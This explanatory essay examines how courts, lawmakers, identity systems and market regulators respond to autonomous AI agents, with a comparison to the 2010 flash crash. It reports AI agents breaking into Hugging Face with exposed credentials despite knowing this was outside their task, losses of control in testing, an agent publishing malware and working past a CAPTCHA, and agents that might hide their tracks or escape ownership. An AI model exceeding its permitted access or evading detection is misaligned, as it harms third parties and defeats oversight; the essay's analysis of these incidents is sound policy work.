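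On 29 September, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, in the first known suit seeking to hold a developer liable for its rogue agents. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's claim that OpenAI's staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". LASST is suing under California's hacking statute and Unfair Competition Law. It wants an order barring OpenAI from unauthorised access, including by its agents, and does not ask for damages. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Hugging Face is not a party, so LASST has to argue that it was itself harmed by having to divert staff and money to the incident. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

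LASST also cites AB 316, a 2025 California law that stops defendants in civil cases from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own. LASST still has to prove the rest of its case, including what OpenAI's staff knew.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took a different route on 16 November, suing OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, a broad and very old category of harm to the community. He doesn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face, and he concentrates on how much the company knew about the danger. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing but publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. Bonta calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable". *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes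 after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out" one company for a problem that every major lab has identified.

The deterrent effect of Bonta's suit depends on how the court counts violations, which it has not yet decided. He wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business arm. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by both, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But Bonta also accuses the company of misleading the public about its testing, and if the court counted a million misled users as a million violations by both, the total would be $5 billion. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also wants an injunction and an order to give up profits from the conduct, known as disgorgement.

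### Making people and companies pay

The simplest remedy is to make liability independent of intent. Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that rules about intent could let companies use AI without liability, because AI lacks intentions in the human sense. Drawing on the law on defective products, they would hold the people who design, deploy and use AI to an objective standard, such as reasonable care or strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it was. Under a reasonable care standard, a court would ask whether OpenAI took reasonable precautions, such as giving each test run separate credentials, and would not need to find that an employee wanted the break-in.

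Ayres and Balkin argue that the law requires intent in order to protect human freedom, which a program does not have. That is a good argument for civil liability but a weaker one for prison, since the defendants in a criminal trial would be people. Gervais and Nay use different reasoning to reach a similar result. They would attribute an agent's conduct to a person or company, much as employers already answer for what their staff do at work, without making the agent a legal person.

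Bills in Congress would move American law in this direction. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to extend the CFAA to the operators and developers of agents, who would face both criminal charges and civil suits. In Mills's summary, a developer would be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions if it knew, or had reason to know, what its system could do. "Had reason to know" is close to negligence, so the bill would close the gap for careless release. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that "recklessly" causes damage, which could leave courts to decide what recklessness means for software. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a separate bill to make it easier for outsiders to sue AI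 developers. Neither bill is certain to pass, and Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley is at odds with much of his party and the White House over new AI rules.

Liability works only if investigators can find the responsible company and it can pay. Attribution took nine days in July, and volunteers could not trace most of the agent activity they found in September. Laws requiring companies to report incidents would help by making punishment more likely without requiring victims to trace the activity themselves.

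When a self-sovereign agent causes harm, a court could hold liable only people who were previously involved with it, such as the person who released it or perhaps the developer of its model. Fear of liability might prevent some releases, but once the agent is running on its own, fining its former owner does not change its incentives. Suing the developer of an open-weight model is also hard to justify if the developer took reasonable care and someone else removed the safeguards.

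### Agents that obey without fear

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose putting legal duties on AI agents themselves. In high-stakes settings such as government, the law would require developers to design agents that refuse to break important laws, even when their users tell them to. O'Keefe and colleagues think programmers no longer need to translate a few rules into code, as earlier scholars imagined, because current models can already read and reason about laws written in ordinary language.

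They present the idea as a complement to liability, partly because governments and their officials are often immune from lawsuits. It also avoids Becker's problem, since an agent that refuses to steal because of its training will refuse even when it has nothing to lose and no chance of getting caught. The refusal could persist after the agent loses its owner, so this is the most promising of the proposals for dealing with a self-sovereign agent that escapes by accident.

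Designing agents to obey the law is difficult. In the July break-in, agents often knew that the attack was outside their task but went ahead anyway. An agent that wants to obey the law can also break it by misjudging the facts. Claude Mythos 5, for example, published real malware because it thought it was in a simulation. And someone who deliberately releases an agent can choose an open-weight model and train it to stop obeying the law. O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal would therefore do least against the people Ball has met who intend to release their own agents.

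*AI Crime*, a research project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, proposes building deterrence into AI agents. It places agents in a new category between persons and things, in which they may commit crimes intentionally but, like young children, do not deserve punishment. Developers would have to give them a compliance mechanism, such as an "AI deterrence formula" drawn from the economics of crime. Courts would punish only people who left the mechanism out or carelessly delegated to an agent.

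Such a formula could subtract an expected penalty from whatever the agent is trying to maximise. Suppose solving a task is worth 1 point and the penalty for a break-in is 100. If the agent multiplies the penalty by its chance of getting caught, it will break in whenever that chance is below 1%, and it can gain by hiding its tracks. Developers could apply the full penalty regardless of the chance of detection, but they would still have to recognise break-ins during training to teach the agent what the penalty is for. OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded break-ins instead. A large enough reward can also outweigh the penalty, which isn't true of a refusal.

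The Max Planck proposal has much the same strengths and weaknesses as law-following AI when an agent has no owner. The mechanism would keep working if the agent escaped with it intact, but there would be nobody to repair it or to punish for tampering with it.

### Punishing the agent itself

Of the four proposals, only Ball's proposals to freeze the assets of criminal agents and bar those agents from lawful business put pressure on an ownerless agent after its release. In Becker's terms, they raise S above zero and lower the relative gain from crime, because an honest agent keeps its access to paid work.

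One form of deterrence would punish agents by model family. If one agent, or more realistically many, committed crimes, every self-sovereign agent running on the same model would lose access. Ball suggests that this could give agents that help develop future models a reason to make their successors behave well. That would work only if those agents cared what happened to their successors. Collective punishment would also fall on agents that had done nothing wrong, giving them less reason to stay honest.

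All of this depends on the persistent identifiers that Ball also wants, and freezing an agent's money requires a bank or exchange that handles it. Even then, an agent with $5,000 risks at most $5,000 of savings for a theft that might bring in millions.

Freezing an AI agent's assets can be useful even if it deters nothing, because an agent that cannot pay for computing power stops running. Prison similarly prevents some crimes by keeping offenders locked up. Against an ownerless agent, cutting off its money may be more dependable than deterrence, although this comes after the harm and fails if the agent can steal computing power or has copies with money elsewhere.

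### Level 2 naivety or a problem of proof

The gap in the hacking laws is level 2 naivety. Prosecutors could have charged employees who did what OpenAI's agents did, so the law is weaker against agents than against equally capable people. Inexperience is also a plausible cause, since legislators in 1986 had little reason to imagine that someone could break into another company's computers through carelessness alone. By contrast, legislators have had centuries of experience with careless owners of dangerous animals, and Knoller's conviction reflects it.

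The Act leaves out accidents on purpose, as someone who thinks agents are ordinary software could point out. But the exemption made more sense when software that ended up on the wrong network usually did little damage.

Threatening a self-sovereign agent with a fine or prison would also be level 2 naivety, as would a long search for an owner who does not exist. So far this is only a prediction, since every agent in the known break-ins of 2026 ran on computers that a company or person controlled.

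The difficulty of proving what OpenAI's managers knew also arises in cases without AI. Indiana prosecutors faced it when they charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a fire in one of its Pintos. They argued that executives had known the fuel tank was dangerous, and the jury acquitted the company. A new category of offender would not have helped them. It also would not help against the hackers behind the 2025 espionage campaign. The CFAA already covers what they did, but American police have long struggled to arrest people who hack for the Chinese state.

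Tracing an agent to its owner is usually a familiar problem too, because people also hide behind stolen accounts and rented servers. If Bonta wins and the penalty is $400,000, the response would fail at level 3, but it would count as naivety only if courts punished familiar kinds of corporate carelessness more effectively.

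## Identity checks that assume a human being

A court can punish an offender only after someone has identified them, and banks and website operators want to know who they are dealing with before anything goes wrong. Each check they use establishes one narrow fact. The institution then assumes that a human passed the check and that the same human will carry out whatever actions follow.

| Check | What passing it shows | What the institution assumes |
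|---|---|---|
| Password or security token | The visitor has a secret | The secret's owner is using it |
| CAPTCHA | Someone or something solved a puzzle that was once hard for software | A person is at the keyboard and will stay there |
| Bank identity check | A face matches a document | The camera saw a real face, and its owner will run the account |
| Proof of personhood | The credential's holder once enrolled as a unique human being | That person still controls it |

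The assumption that whoever enters a password is its owner was weak long before AI agents, because thieves have always used stolen passwords. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did the same with credentials that other people had exposed. Agents that work for customers, such as Perplexity's shopping browser, also use their customers' passwords, so a login page may be unable to distinguish a customer from a thief or a helpful agent.

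### Puzzles for keeping out software

A website may require visitors to solve a CAPTCHA, such as reading warped letters or picking out matching pictures, before they can register or post. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining CAPTCHA*, calls the premise economic, because the task had to be easy for a person but expensive to automate. CAPTCHAs never kept out everyone who was willing to pay, since automated scripts can send them to paid human workers, who solve them for a fraction of a cent each, as Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) note in *Personhood credentials*.

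AI models increasingly solve CAPTCHAs without human workers. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested agents on 20 modern puzzle types and found that all fell well short of people, who succeeded 93.3% of the time. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74% and GPT-5.4 70%. The two tests used different puzzles, so these scores are only roughly comparable with the human rate.

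Song and colleagues got those scores on clean pages. The models did worse when clutter surrounded the puzzle, and worse again when they also had to produce a believable sequence of clicks and drags. But developers have since released stronger models, and even an agent that succeeds only 70% of the time will fail three times in a row just 2.7% of the time, if each attempt is independent. Websites can hardly forbid second attempts, because people need them too.

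Reports about the newest models conflict. Claude Mythos 5 met a CAPTCHA when it registered with PyPI, the software library where it uploaded its malware. It spent hundreds of pages of a 1,022-page transcript on the CAPTCHA, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA*. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, contrasts this with unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra completed all 48 levels of a CAPTCHA game, and says it is hard to know what to believe. The accounts could both be true, because solving a puzzle and operating the page around it are different skills. Claude, for example, struggled at one point to recognise that the CAPTCHA had opened in a new window.

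The CAPTCHA delayed Claude but did not stop it, which is a level 3 failure. A human hacker of equal ability would probably have passed in seconds, so the puzzle worked better against Claude than it would have against a person, and the failure is not evidence of naivety toward AI agents.

Honest developers also have a reason to weaken this defence by building agents that can solve CAPTCHAs. Song and colleagues treat CAPTCHAs as a barrier that an agent must get past to act for its user, and a customer whose agent gets stuck at a checkout will want a better agent.

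### A face and a document

Banks that open accounts remotely often ask for a photograph of an identity document and a selfie or short video. Adler and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI tools could already produce a realistic selfie of a person holding a supposed driving licence. They also thought lifelike avatars were making some official advice out of date, such as the suggestion from NIST, the US standards agency, to have applicants on a video call move their heads to show that the video was live. NIST also rated biometric comparison as the strongest kind of evidence, even when done remotely, but noted that the usual error rate "does not account for spoofing attacks".

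There is less evidence on how often such attacks succeed. Biometric Update, a trade publication, reports that injection attacks, which feed false images into the checking software, are growing and that vendors are turning to standards testing. People can be fooled too, as when an Arup employee paid criminals after a video call with faked participants. But no model fooled the identity check in the AI Security Institute's tests. On this evidence, criminals with good image tools are a more immediate danger than agents acting alone.

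Banks can make forgery harder by relying less on how a document looks. Some passports and national identity cards contain a chip with cryptographically signed data, including a picture of the holder's face. A bank that reads the chip can confirm that the document is genuine, but it still has to establish that the face in front of the camera is real.

Checks that look for signs of AI can also exclude humans. Adler and colleagues imagine a man who loses his speech after an illness and recovers it with an AI copy of his own voice. Companies that filter out synthetic voices would hang up on him. He needs a way to show he is human that doesn't depend on how he sounds.

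### How proof of personhood works

Proof of personhood shows that an account belongs to a unique human being, with or without revealing which one. Adler and colleagues propose a private form of it, the personhood credential. They based it on two things that AI could not do in 2024: pass as a person offline and break the best cryptography. In one version it works like this:

1. The applicant gives an issuer, such as a government or a charity, evidence of being a real person who has no credential from that issuer.
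2. The applicant gets a pair of linked numbers, called keys. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid credentials, and the applicant keeps the private key secret.
3. When a website asks for proof, the person's device shows that it holds a private key matching some public key on the list. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else, including which key it is.
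4. The device also computes a pseudonym for that website.

The pseudonym can be written as N = f(k, s), where k is the private key, s identifies the website and f is a function that nobody can practically reverse. A person always gets the same N on a given forum, so the forum can refuse a second account or enforce a ban. The same person gets a different N on a dating site, so the two sites can't tell from the credential that they share a user, even if they compare records. The issuer never learns where anyone used the credential.

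Enrollment, the first step, is the difficult part. An issuer can rely on existing identity documents, biometrics such as fingerprints, or vouching by people who have already enrolled. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) gives BrightID and Proof of Humanity as examples of vouching, while another system, Idena, gives its participants a kind of Turing test. Vouching is good evidence that someone exists but weaker evidence that they are enrolling for the first time, because a person with two separate circles of friends may get two credentials.

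Adler and colleagues want several issuers, each giving a person at most one credential. People could then hold a few credentials but not thousands, and nobody would depend on a single organisation for access to the internet.

World ID, the largest such system, uses iris scans. *Prevent Double Human*, by the blogger signumgc, describes enrolling at a public event. The visitor, who is not asked for a name, looks into a device called an Orb while holding a phone beside it. The Orb scans the iris, creates a unique identifier, sends the data to the phone and deletes its own copy.

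### Enrolment and objections

World had enrolled 10 million people by January 2025, according to Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million ‘verified humans’ amid continued legal blocks*. By July 2026, more than 18 million people, or roughly one in 450 worldwide, had visited an Orb, according to Eightco (2026), an investor in the project. Eightco also says 39 million people have "joined", but joining doesn't require a scan. In 2025, Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs* reported the same gap between World ID holders and people World had verified.

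Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) puts the number of people with a World ID in North America at about 1.1 million. An American bank that required one would therefore turn away nearly all its customers. For now, companies can only offer it as an option. Tinder, for example, lets American users show that a real person is behind a profile. World made its app available in more than 150 countries in October, but EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) notes that full proof of being human still requires an Orb.

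Governments have objected to how World handles personal data. Fortune (2025) listed investigations in Germany and Argentina and bans in Spain and Hong Kong, though regulators have lifted some restrictions. Tools for Humanity, the company behind World, replied that it stores no biometric data and that the verification stays on the user's phone. That answers only part of the objection, because a biometric system has to compare each new scan with something derived from earlier ones to check whether someone has enrolled before. Encryption can protect that information, but users have to trust that the company has done it properly.

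They also have to trust the hardware. Adler and colleagues warn that outsiders can't easily confirm that a proprietary scanner has no back door, even when its maker publishes the design, as World has. A dishonest issuer could also create credentials for people who don't exist. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, adds that whoever controls the Orbs could track people across borders, and that hostile states might tamper with the devices or secretly acquire World IDs.

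World offers people cryptocurrency for enrolling, which may attract those who need money more than a credential. Its connection to OpenAI is also awkward. Sam Altman, who co-founded Tools for Humanity, runs OpenAI, whose agents are one reason websites might want a system like World.

### When the human is for rent

Even a perfect Orb shows only that a person was present at enrolment. That person can later lend the credential, sell it to a criminal or let an AI agent use it. Banks already face a similar problem with money mules, people who let criminals use their accounts. AI agents make this weakness more valuable to exploit, because one buyer can now run thousands of borrowed identities without hiring anyone to operate them.

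A one-per-person limit can still help by making false accounts expensive. In a hypothetical case where opening an account costs 5 cents and people rent out their credentials for $5 each, the limit raises the cost of each extra account from 5 cents to at least $5.

| What the attacker wants | Cost without a limit | Cost with one account per credential on each site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 account | $0.05 | $5.05 |
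| 10,000 accounts on one site | $500 | $50,500 |
| 10,000 accounts on each of 20 sites | $10,000 | $60,000 |

The limit makes flooding a single site 101 times as expensive. A spammer who earns $1 from each account would give up, but a fraudster who earns $20 from each would not. The limit also makes bans more effective, because the attacker has to rent another person's credential to replace each account the site closes.

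Attacking 20 sites costs only six times as much as it would without the limit, because the attacker can use each rented credential on all of them. The sites can't warn one another about a credential because each sees a different pseudonym, which also protects honest users' privacy.

A rogue agent that needs only one account, as Claude Mythos 5 did on PyPI, pays about $5. A group of agents can also share an account to exchange messages. Proof of personhood mainly defends against crowds of fake people and offers little protection against a single capable agent.

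If a website lets one credential open any number of accounts, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear, where people verify accounts and hand them to AI. A market for illicit account registration already exists, and they cite an estimate that it was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022.

Issuers can make credentials harder to rent out by having them expire or by checking regularly that the original holder still has them. Daily checks would force an attacker to keep going back to the people who rented out their credentials, but they would also annoy other holders. No schedule stops a willing holder from opening a dating profile and letting an agent write the messages. A website might notice that such an account is active at all hours, and if it doesn't, the harm is limited to one profile rather than thousands.

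### Identifiers for the agents themselves

Websites could ask agents to say which agent they are instead of asking them to prove that they are human. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose an ID for each instance of an AI system, which in the simplest case is a single chat session. The ID would contain a unique identifier and could link to information such as the system's safety documentation, past incidents, and any agents that the instance created or that created it. A telephone company investigating a scam call could then trace a sub-agent back to the agent that launched it.

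An ID is useful only if others can verify it. Chan and colleagues consider three attacks: altering an ID on its way to the recipient, forging one in a company's name, and attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. They think existing tools could handle these, namely encrypted connections, digital signatures, and a cryptographic link between the ID and the agent's output.

Such a system would have helped the moderator of DseWiki. A signed ID would have been good evidence of whose agents were involved, unlike the account names that mentioned OpenAI, and the moderator would have known where to complain. This would have worked only if OpenAI had attached IDs to agents in training, in a way the agents could not undo. IDs would have helped Hugging Face less, because an agent that logs in with a stolen credential can leave out its own ID.

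Adler and colleagues argue that people with trustworthy agents will want to verify them, so others will come to distrust the agents that remain unverified. This is persuasive for agents that admit to being agents, but an agent that poses as a person looks like the many people who have no credential, so a missing ID is hard to interpret.

In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball proposes a three-part scheme. People could speak anonymously online while showing that they are human. An agent that works for someone would reveal whose it is, at least when it does business. Self-sovereign agents would get their own identifiers, but by default they could not do certain things, such as buy houses or operate bulldozers.

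The third part is the hardest to build. Human credentials are scarce because each one requires a human body, but an agent can copy itself. A blacklisted agent could start a copy and register it as a newcomer, unless registering required a large deposit or a human sponsor. Ball's alternative ties the identifier to the model family, which avoids this problem because a copy runs on the same model. But someone would have to establish which model an ownerless agent was running on, and the agent would have a reason to lie.

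Some of the components already exist. *AICID* (2026) describes a prototype register for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. Each system gets a permanent number and a public profile, which should list at least the underlying model and the human operator. Standards for people's credentials are further along. In 2024, NIST was revising its digital identity guidelines, and the World Wide Web Consortium already had a standard format for signed digital credentials, which issuers could adapt for proof of personhood. Adler and colleagues wanted similar credentials for agents, modelled on the certificates browsers use to check that they have reached the right website.

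Ball doubts that the United States can build such a system, partly because he thinks the government is generally incompetent and partly because Americans distrust federal identity schemes. He suggests that a company or non-profit that doesn't exist yet might do better.

### Letting honest agents in

Delegation lets a website admit agents that a verified person has authorized. The website then doesn't lose customers by blocking all agents, and it has more control than if it admitted any agent with a customer's password. In March 2026, World announced AgentKit, a tool that lets a verified person delegate their World ID to AI agents. World is also working with the software companies Okta and Vercel on ways to show that a human approved an agent's action. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World has since launched tools for banks that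 include checks on agents.

With delegation, a website can count all of one person's agents together. If a ticket seller allows four tickets per person, someone with a hundred agents still gets four. The seller can also suspend the person if the agents misbehave, without learning the person's name. But delegation makes renting out a credential easier, because a person who used to hand it over secretly can now authorise a stranger's agent through an official tool. Requiring human approval doesn't solve this, since someone who is paid to approve will approve everything.

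The safest approach is therefore to let an ID grant only limited access. Chan and colleagues suggest giving agents their own software interfaces, which can restrict what they do more precisely than a web page can. Agents that show an ID could skip CAPTCHAs, which gives honest users a reason to cooperate, while those without one would face rate limits. Chan and colleagues would require IDs only where an agent can do serious damage, such as in large payments. Even then, a bank should assume that some agents with valid IDs are hijacked or rented.

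### What happens to anonymous speech

Ball would end anonymity for people who rent large amounts of computing power or order synthetic DNA, but keep it for speech. Personhood credentials are compatible with this, because a forum learns only that a poster is human. Adler and colleagues still see several ways these credentials could discourage people from speaking. People may not believe that the credential hides their identity. Readers may dismiss anyone who posts without one. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and someone who broke a forum's rules by accident could not start again under a new name.

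Doing nothing also puts anonymity at risk. Websites overwhelmed by fake accounts may demand passports if they have no private way to check that users are human. Adler and colleagues mention a Chinese proposal for a national system that would link online activity to legal identities.

IDs for agents could undermine this privacy even if they never contain a user's name. A person with a personhood credential has a different pseudonym on every site, but an agent's ID has to stay the same across sites so that one site can warn another about it. Chan and colleagues point out that companies could use such an ID to track an agent across the internet, much as they track people with cookies, and that governments could force an AI company to reveal whose agent it is. An agent that runs its owner's errands for a year would leave a detailed record of the owner's life. A dissident would be safer posting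 directly than through an agent, unless agents also used a different ID on each site. But then a site that caught a rogue agent would have no way to identify it to other sites.

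## How regulators adapted after the 2010 flash crash

Futures markets already combine anonymity with accountability. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), traders cannot see who is on the other side of a deal, but the exchange records the accounts behind each trade. Computer programs do much of the trading, so financial regulators have long experience with software that acts on its own at high speed. The trading programs of 2010 followed fixed rules, so they were not AI agents, but on 6 May 2010 they took part in a crash that did not trigger the main emergency safeguard for American shares. Regulators spent the next ten years adapting.

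### Twenty minutes on 6 May

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reconstructed the day of the crash in a joint report. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary. Share prices were already falling because of the Greek debt crisis, and buyers were scarce. Buy orders for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies, had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m.

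At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute the program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The company had sold at least this many contracts in a day once before, using manual trading and programs that also took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 took more than five hours on that occasion, compared with 20 minutes this time.

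High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell many times a second, were probably among the first buyers. They avoid holding much for long, so they sold about 2,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44, while trading nearly 140,000 in total. The mutual fund's program then sold faster because volume had risen. But much of that volume came from traders passing contracts to one another, rather than from the many buyers who would have made faster selling sensible.

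Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 the high-frequency traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The regulators compared this to hot potato. The price fell 1.7% in those 15 seconds, and the remaining buy orders came to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the CME stopped E-mini trades for five seconds, though traders could still enter and cancel orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The mutual fund's program ran until about 2:51, selling its remaining 40,000 or so contracts as prices climbed. The market could therefore absorb the order once enough buyers had returned.

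Many individual shares kept falling after the futures had recovered. Automatic systems paused trading at the firms that normally stand ready to buy, and staff had to work out whether the prices were real. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many firms withdrew, and those that switched to manual trading could not keep up.

In some shares the only offers left were "stub quotes", such as an offer to buy at one cent. Firms posted these to meet a formal duty to quote a price and never expected anyone to accept them, but programs did. Schapiro (2010), in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, her Senate testimony as chairman of the SEC, described a share that opened above $40, traded at a penny and closed above $40 again. She thought human involvement would probably have prevented such trades. Like a human-adversary defence, stub quotes had been safe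 only because people would notice an absurd price.

Most prices were back to normal by 3 p.m. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. levels. Investors who had sold at half price had to accept the loss because their trades fell short of that threshold.

### What the fast traders did and did not cause

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every completed E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before. They identified 16 high-frequency traders among more than 15,000 accounts by their behaviour on the earlier days, so that a trader's actions during the crash could not affect its classification.

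These traders behaved during the crash much as they had before it. Their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb an order to sell 75,000 or to have caused selling on that scale. But shortly before the pause they aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts as the price fell significantly further. They also tended to buy when the price was rising and sell when it was falling, as they did on other days. They probably did not start the crash but briefly made it worse by carrying on as usual. The study cannot measure how much worse, because it shows how holdings and prices moved together, not which caused which. It is also not fully independent of the official account, which drew on an early version of it.

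In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, British police arrested a different suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, on American charges. Sarao traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. Prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders about supply or demand. On the day of the crash he had used a program to place large sell orders and keep changing their prices so that they would not be filled. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud.

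Whether Sarao helped cause the crash is disputed. The CFTC said his orders contributed to the imbalance between sellers and buyers. Sceptics reply that he switched the program off minutes before the steepest part of the fall, and that he had used similar methods on many days without a crash. Kirilenko and colleagues cannot settle the question because they had no data on orders that never led to a trade, and spoofers intend to cancel their orders before anyone trades against them.

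### Why the emergency halt did not trigger

American share markets already had an emergency halt in 2010, created after the crash of October 1987. It stopped all trading for between 30 minutes and several hours if the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by about 10%, with longer halts at 20% and 30%. On 6 May the Dow fell by as much as 9.16%. Even a 10% fall would not have triggered the halt, because the 10% threshold did not apply after 2:30 p.m.

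This was level 1 naivety. The market had a response ready, but the event did not count as an emergency under the rule for triggering it. The rule's designers had prepared for a crash like the one in 1987, when prices fell all day across the whole market, not for one that was over in 20 minutes and hit some shares far harder than others.

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) also had a "speed bump" that temporarily switched a share from automatic to manual trading when its price moved quickly. It detected the problem in many shares but applied only on the NYSE. *New Stock-by-Stock Circuit Breakers*, by the SEC's Office of Investor Education and Advocacy, explains that trading continued elsewhere, sometimes at much lower prices. That looks like level 3, a suitable response that was too weak, although Schapiro reported a dispute over whether the speed bump had attracted buyers or driven orders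 to other exchanges.

The CME's five-second pause is evidence that the system was not entirely naive. The exchange had foreseen that a fall in price could trigger a cascade of automatic sales and built a defence that worked within seconds. The SEC had also foreseen some of the danger. In January 2010 it asked for public comments on high-frequency trading, including strategies that deliberately start a price movement. It had taken responsibility for addressing the danger, but had not yet built a defence when the crash came.

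### Weeks for a pause, ten years for a record

The reforms took very different amounts of time, measured here from the day of the crash.

| Reform | What it does | Approved after | In use after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stock circuit breakers | Pause a share that moves 10% in five minutes | 5 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Market access rule | Makes brokers check orders before they reach an exchange | 6 months | 14 months |
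| Stub quote ban | Makes firms quote prices near the market | 6 months | 7 months |
| Price bands | Prevent trades too far from the recent average | 2 years | 3 years |
| New market-wide halts | Stop all trading at a smaller fall than before | 2 years | 3 years |
| Consolidated audit trail | Records orders and trades across all exchanges | 2 years | 10 years |
| System-integrity rules | Make exchanges test their systems and report failures | 4½ years | 5½ years |

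The SEC (2010) approved the first circuit breakers on 10 June. Unlike the NYSE's speed bump, they paused trading in a share on every exchange at once. At first they covered only shares in the S&P 500, and it took until June 2011 to include nearly all the others.

The SEC approved the first new circuit breakers before it knew what had caused the crash. Schapiro and Gensler (2010), in *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*, presented the full joint report 16 weeks later, on 1 October. Circuit breakers do not depend on a correct diagnosis, because a pause in trading gives people time to think, whether the cause is a large sale, a software fault or a spoofer.

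To find the cause, regulators needed data that they did not have in one place. More than 17 million trades in listed shares had taken place between 2 and 3 p.m. alone, and each exchange kept its records differently. Schapiro told the Senate that compiling trading data with existing tools often took weeks or longer. She expected the audit trail to provide, in real time, most of what investigators would need, and the rest within days.

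SEC staff began working on the audit trail in the summer of 2009, before the crash, but brokers did not start reporting share trades until June 2020. After the SEC adopted the rule in July 2012, the exchanges had to agree on a design, and they later replaced the contractor building the system. Critics also objected to a single database of what every American investor buys and sells, and in 2025 the SEC dropped the requirement to report individual investors' names, addresses and birth years.

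Price bands, though a kind of switch, were also slow to introduce. The exchanges took 11 months to propose them, and the SEC extended its own deadline for a decision three times, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plans* (2012). Bands were harder to introduce than pauses because every trading venue had to use the same continually updated prices. The temporary circuit breakers may also have made bands less urgent. The system-integrity rules, known as Regulation SCI, came only after further failures, including a botched start to trading in Facebook's shares in 2012 and a three-hour halt at Nasdaq in 2013.

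### How price bands work

A circuit breaker of the 2010 kind reacts after the price has moved, so some bad trades can happen first. Price bands prevent those trades. For each share, a central system takes the average price over the last five minutes, called the reference price, and calculates

band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage).

For most shares in large companies, the percentage is 5%. If such a share has averaged $25, nobody can trade it below $23.75 or above $26.25.

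Suppose a careless program now tries to sell 50,000 of these shares at any price, but buyers want only 20,000 at $23.75 or more. In 2010 the other 30,000 might have gone to a stub quote for a penny. Price bands now prevent trades at that price. If the remaining shares are on offer at $23.75 and nobody bids that much, the market enters a "limit state". Trading continues normally if buyers take the shares, or the seller withdraws them, within 15 seconds. Otherwise the share's main exchange pauses trading in it everywhere for five minutes, and can extend the pause by another five.

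Under the LULD ("limit up, limit down") Plan, the bands also follow the market. If the average falls to $24, the bands move to $22.80 and $25.20. They move only when the average has changed by at least 1%, and they stay in place for at least 30 seconds. A share can therefore lose most of its value over an afternoon if investors think it is worth less, but it cannot drop to a penny in a second.

### How the reforms performed

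The SEC (2010) wrote the market access rule to stop faulty or excessive orders before they reached an exchange. On 1 August 2012, about a year after brokers had to start complying, a software fault hit Knight Capital, a large American broker. Its system could not recognise when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. It sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 from customers, according to UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*. Knight lost more than $460 million, and investors had to rescue it within days.

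Before the market opened, another of Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. The SEC accepted that Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, but called them a missed opportunity to fix the problem. The test records at Anthropic also contained warning signs that nobody was looking for.

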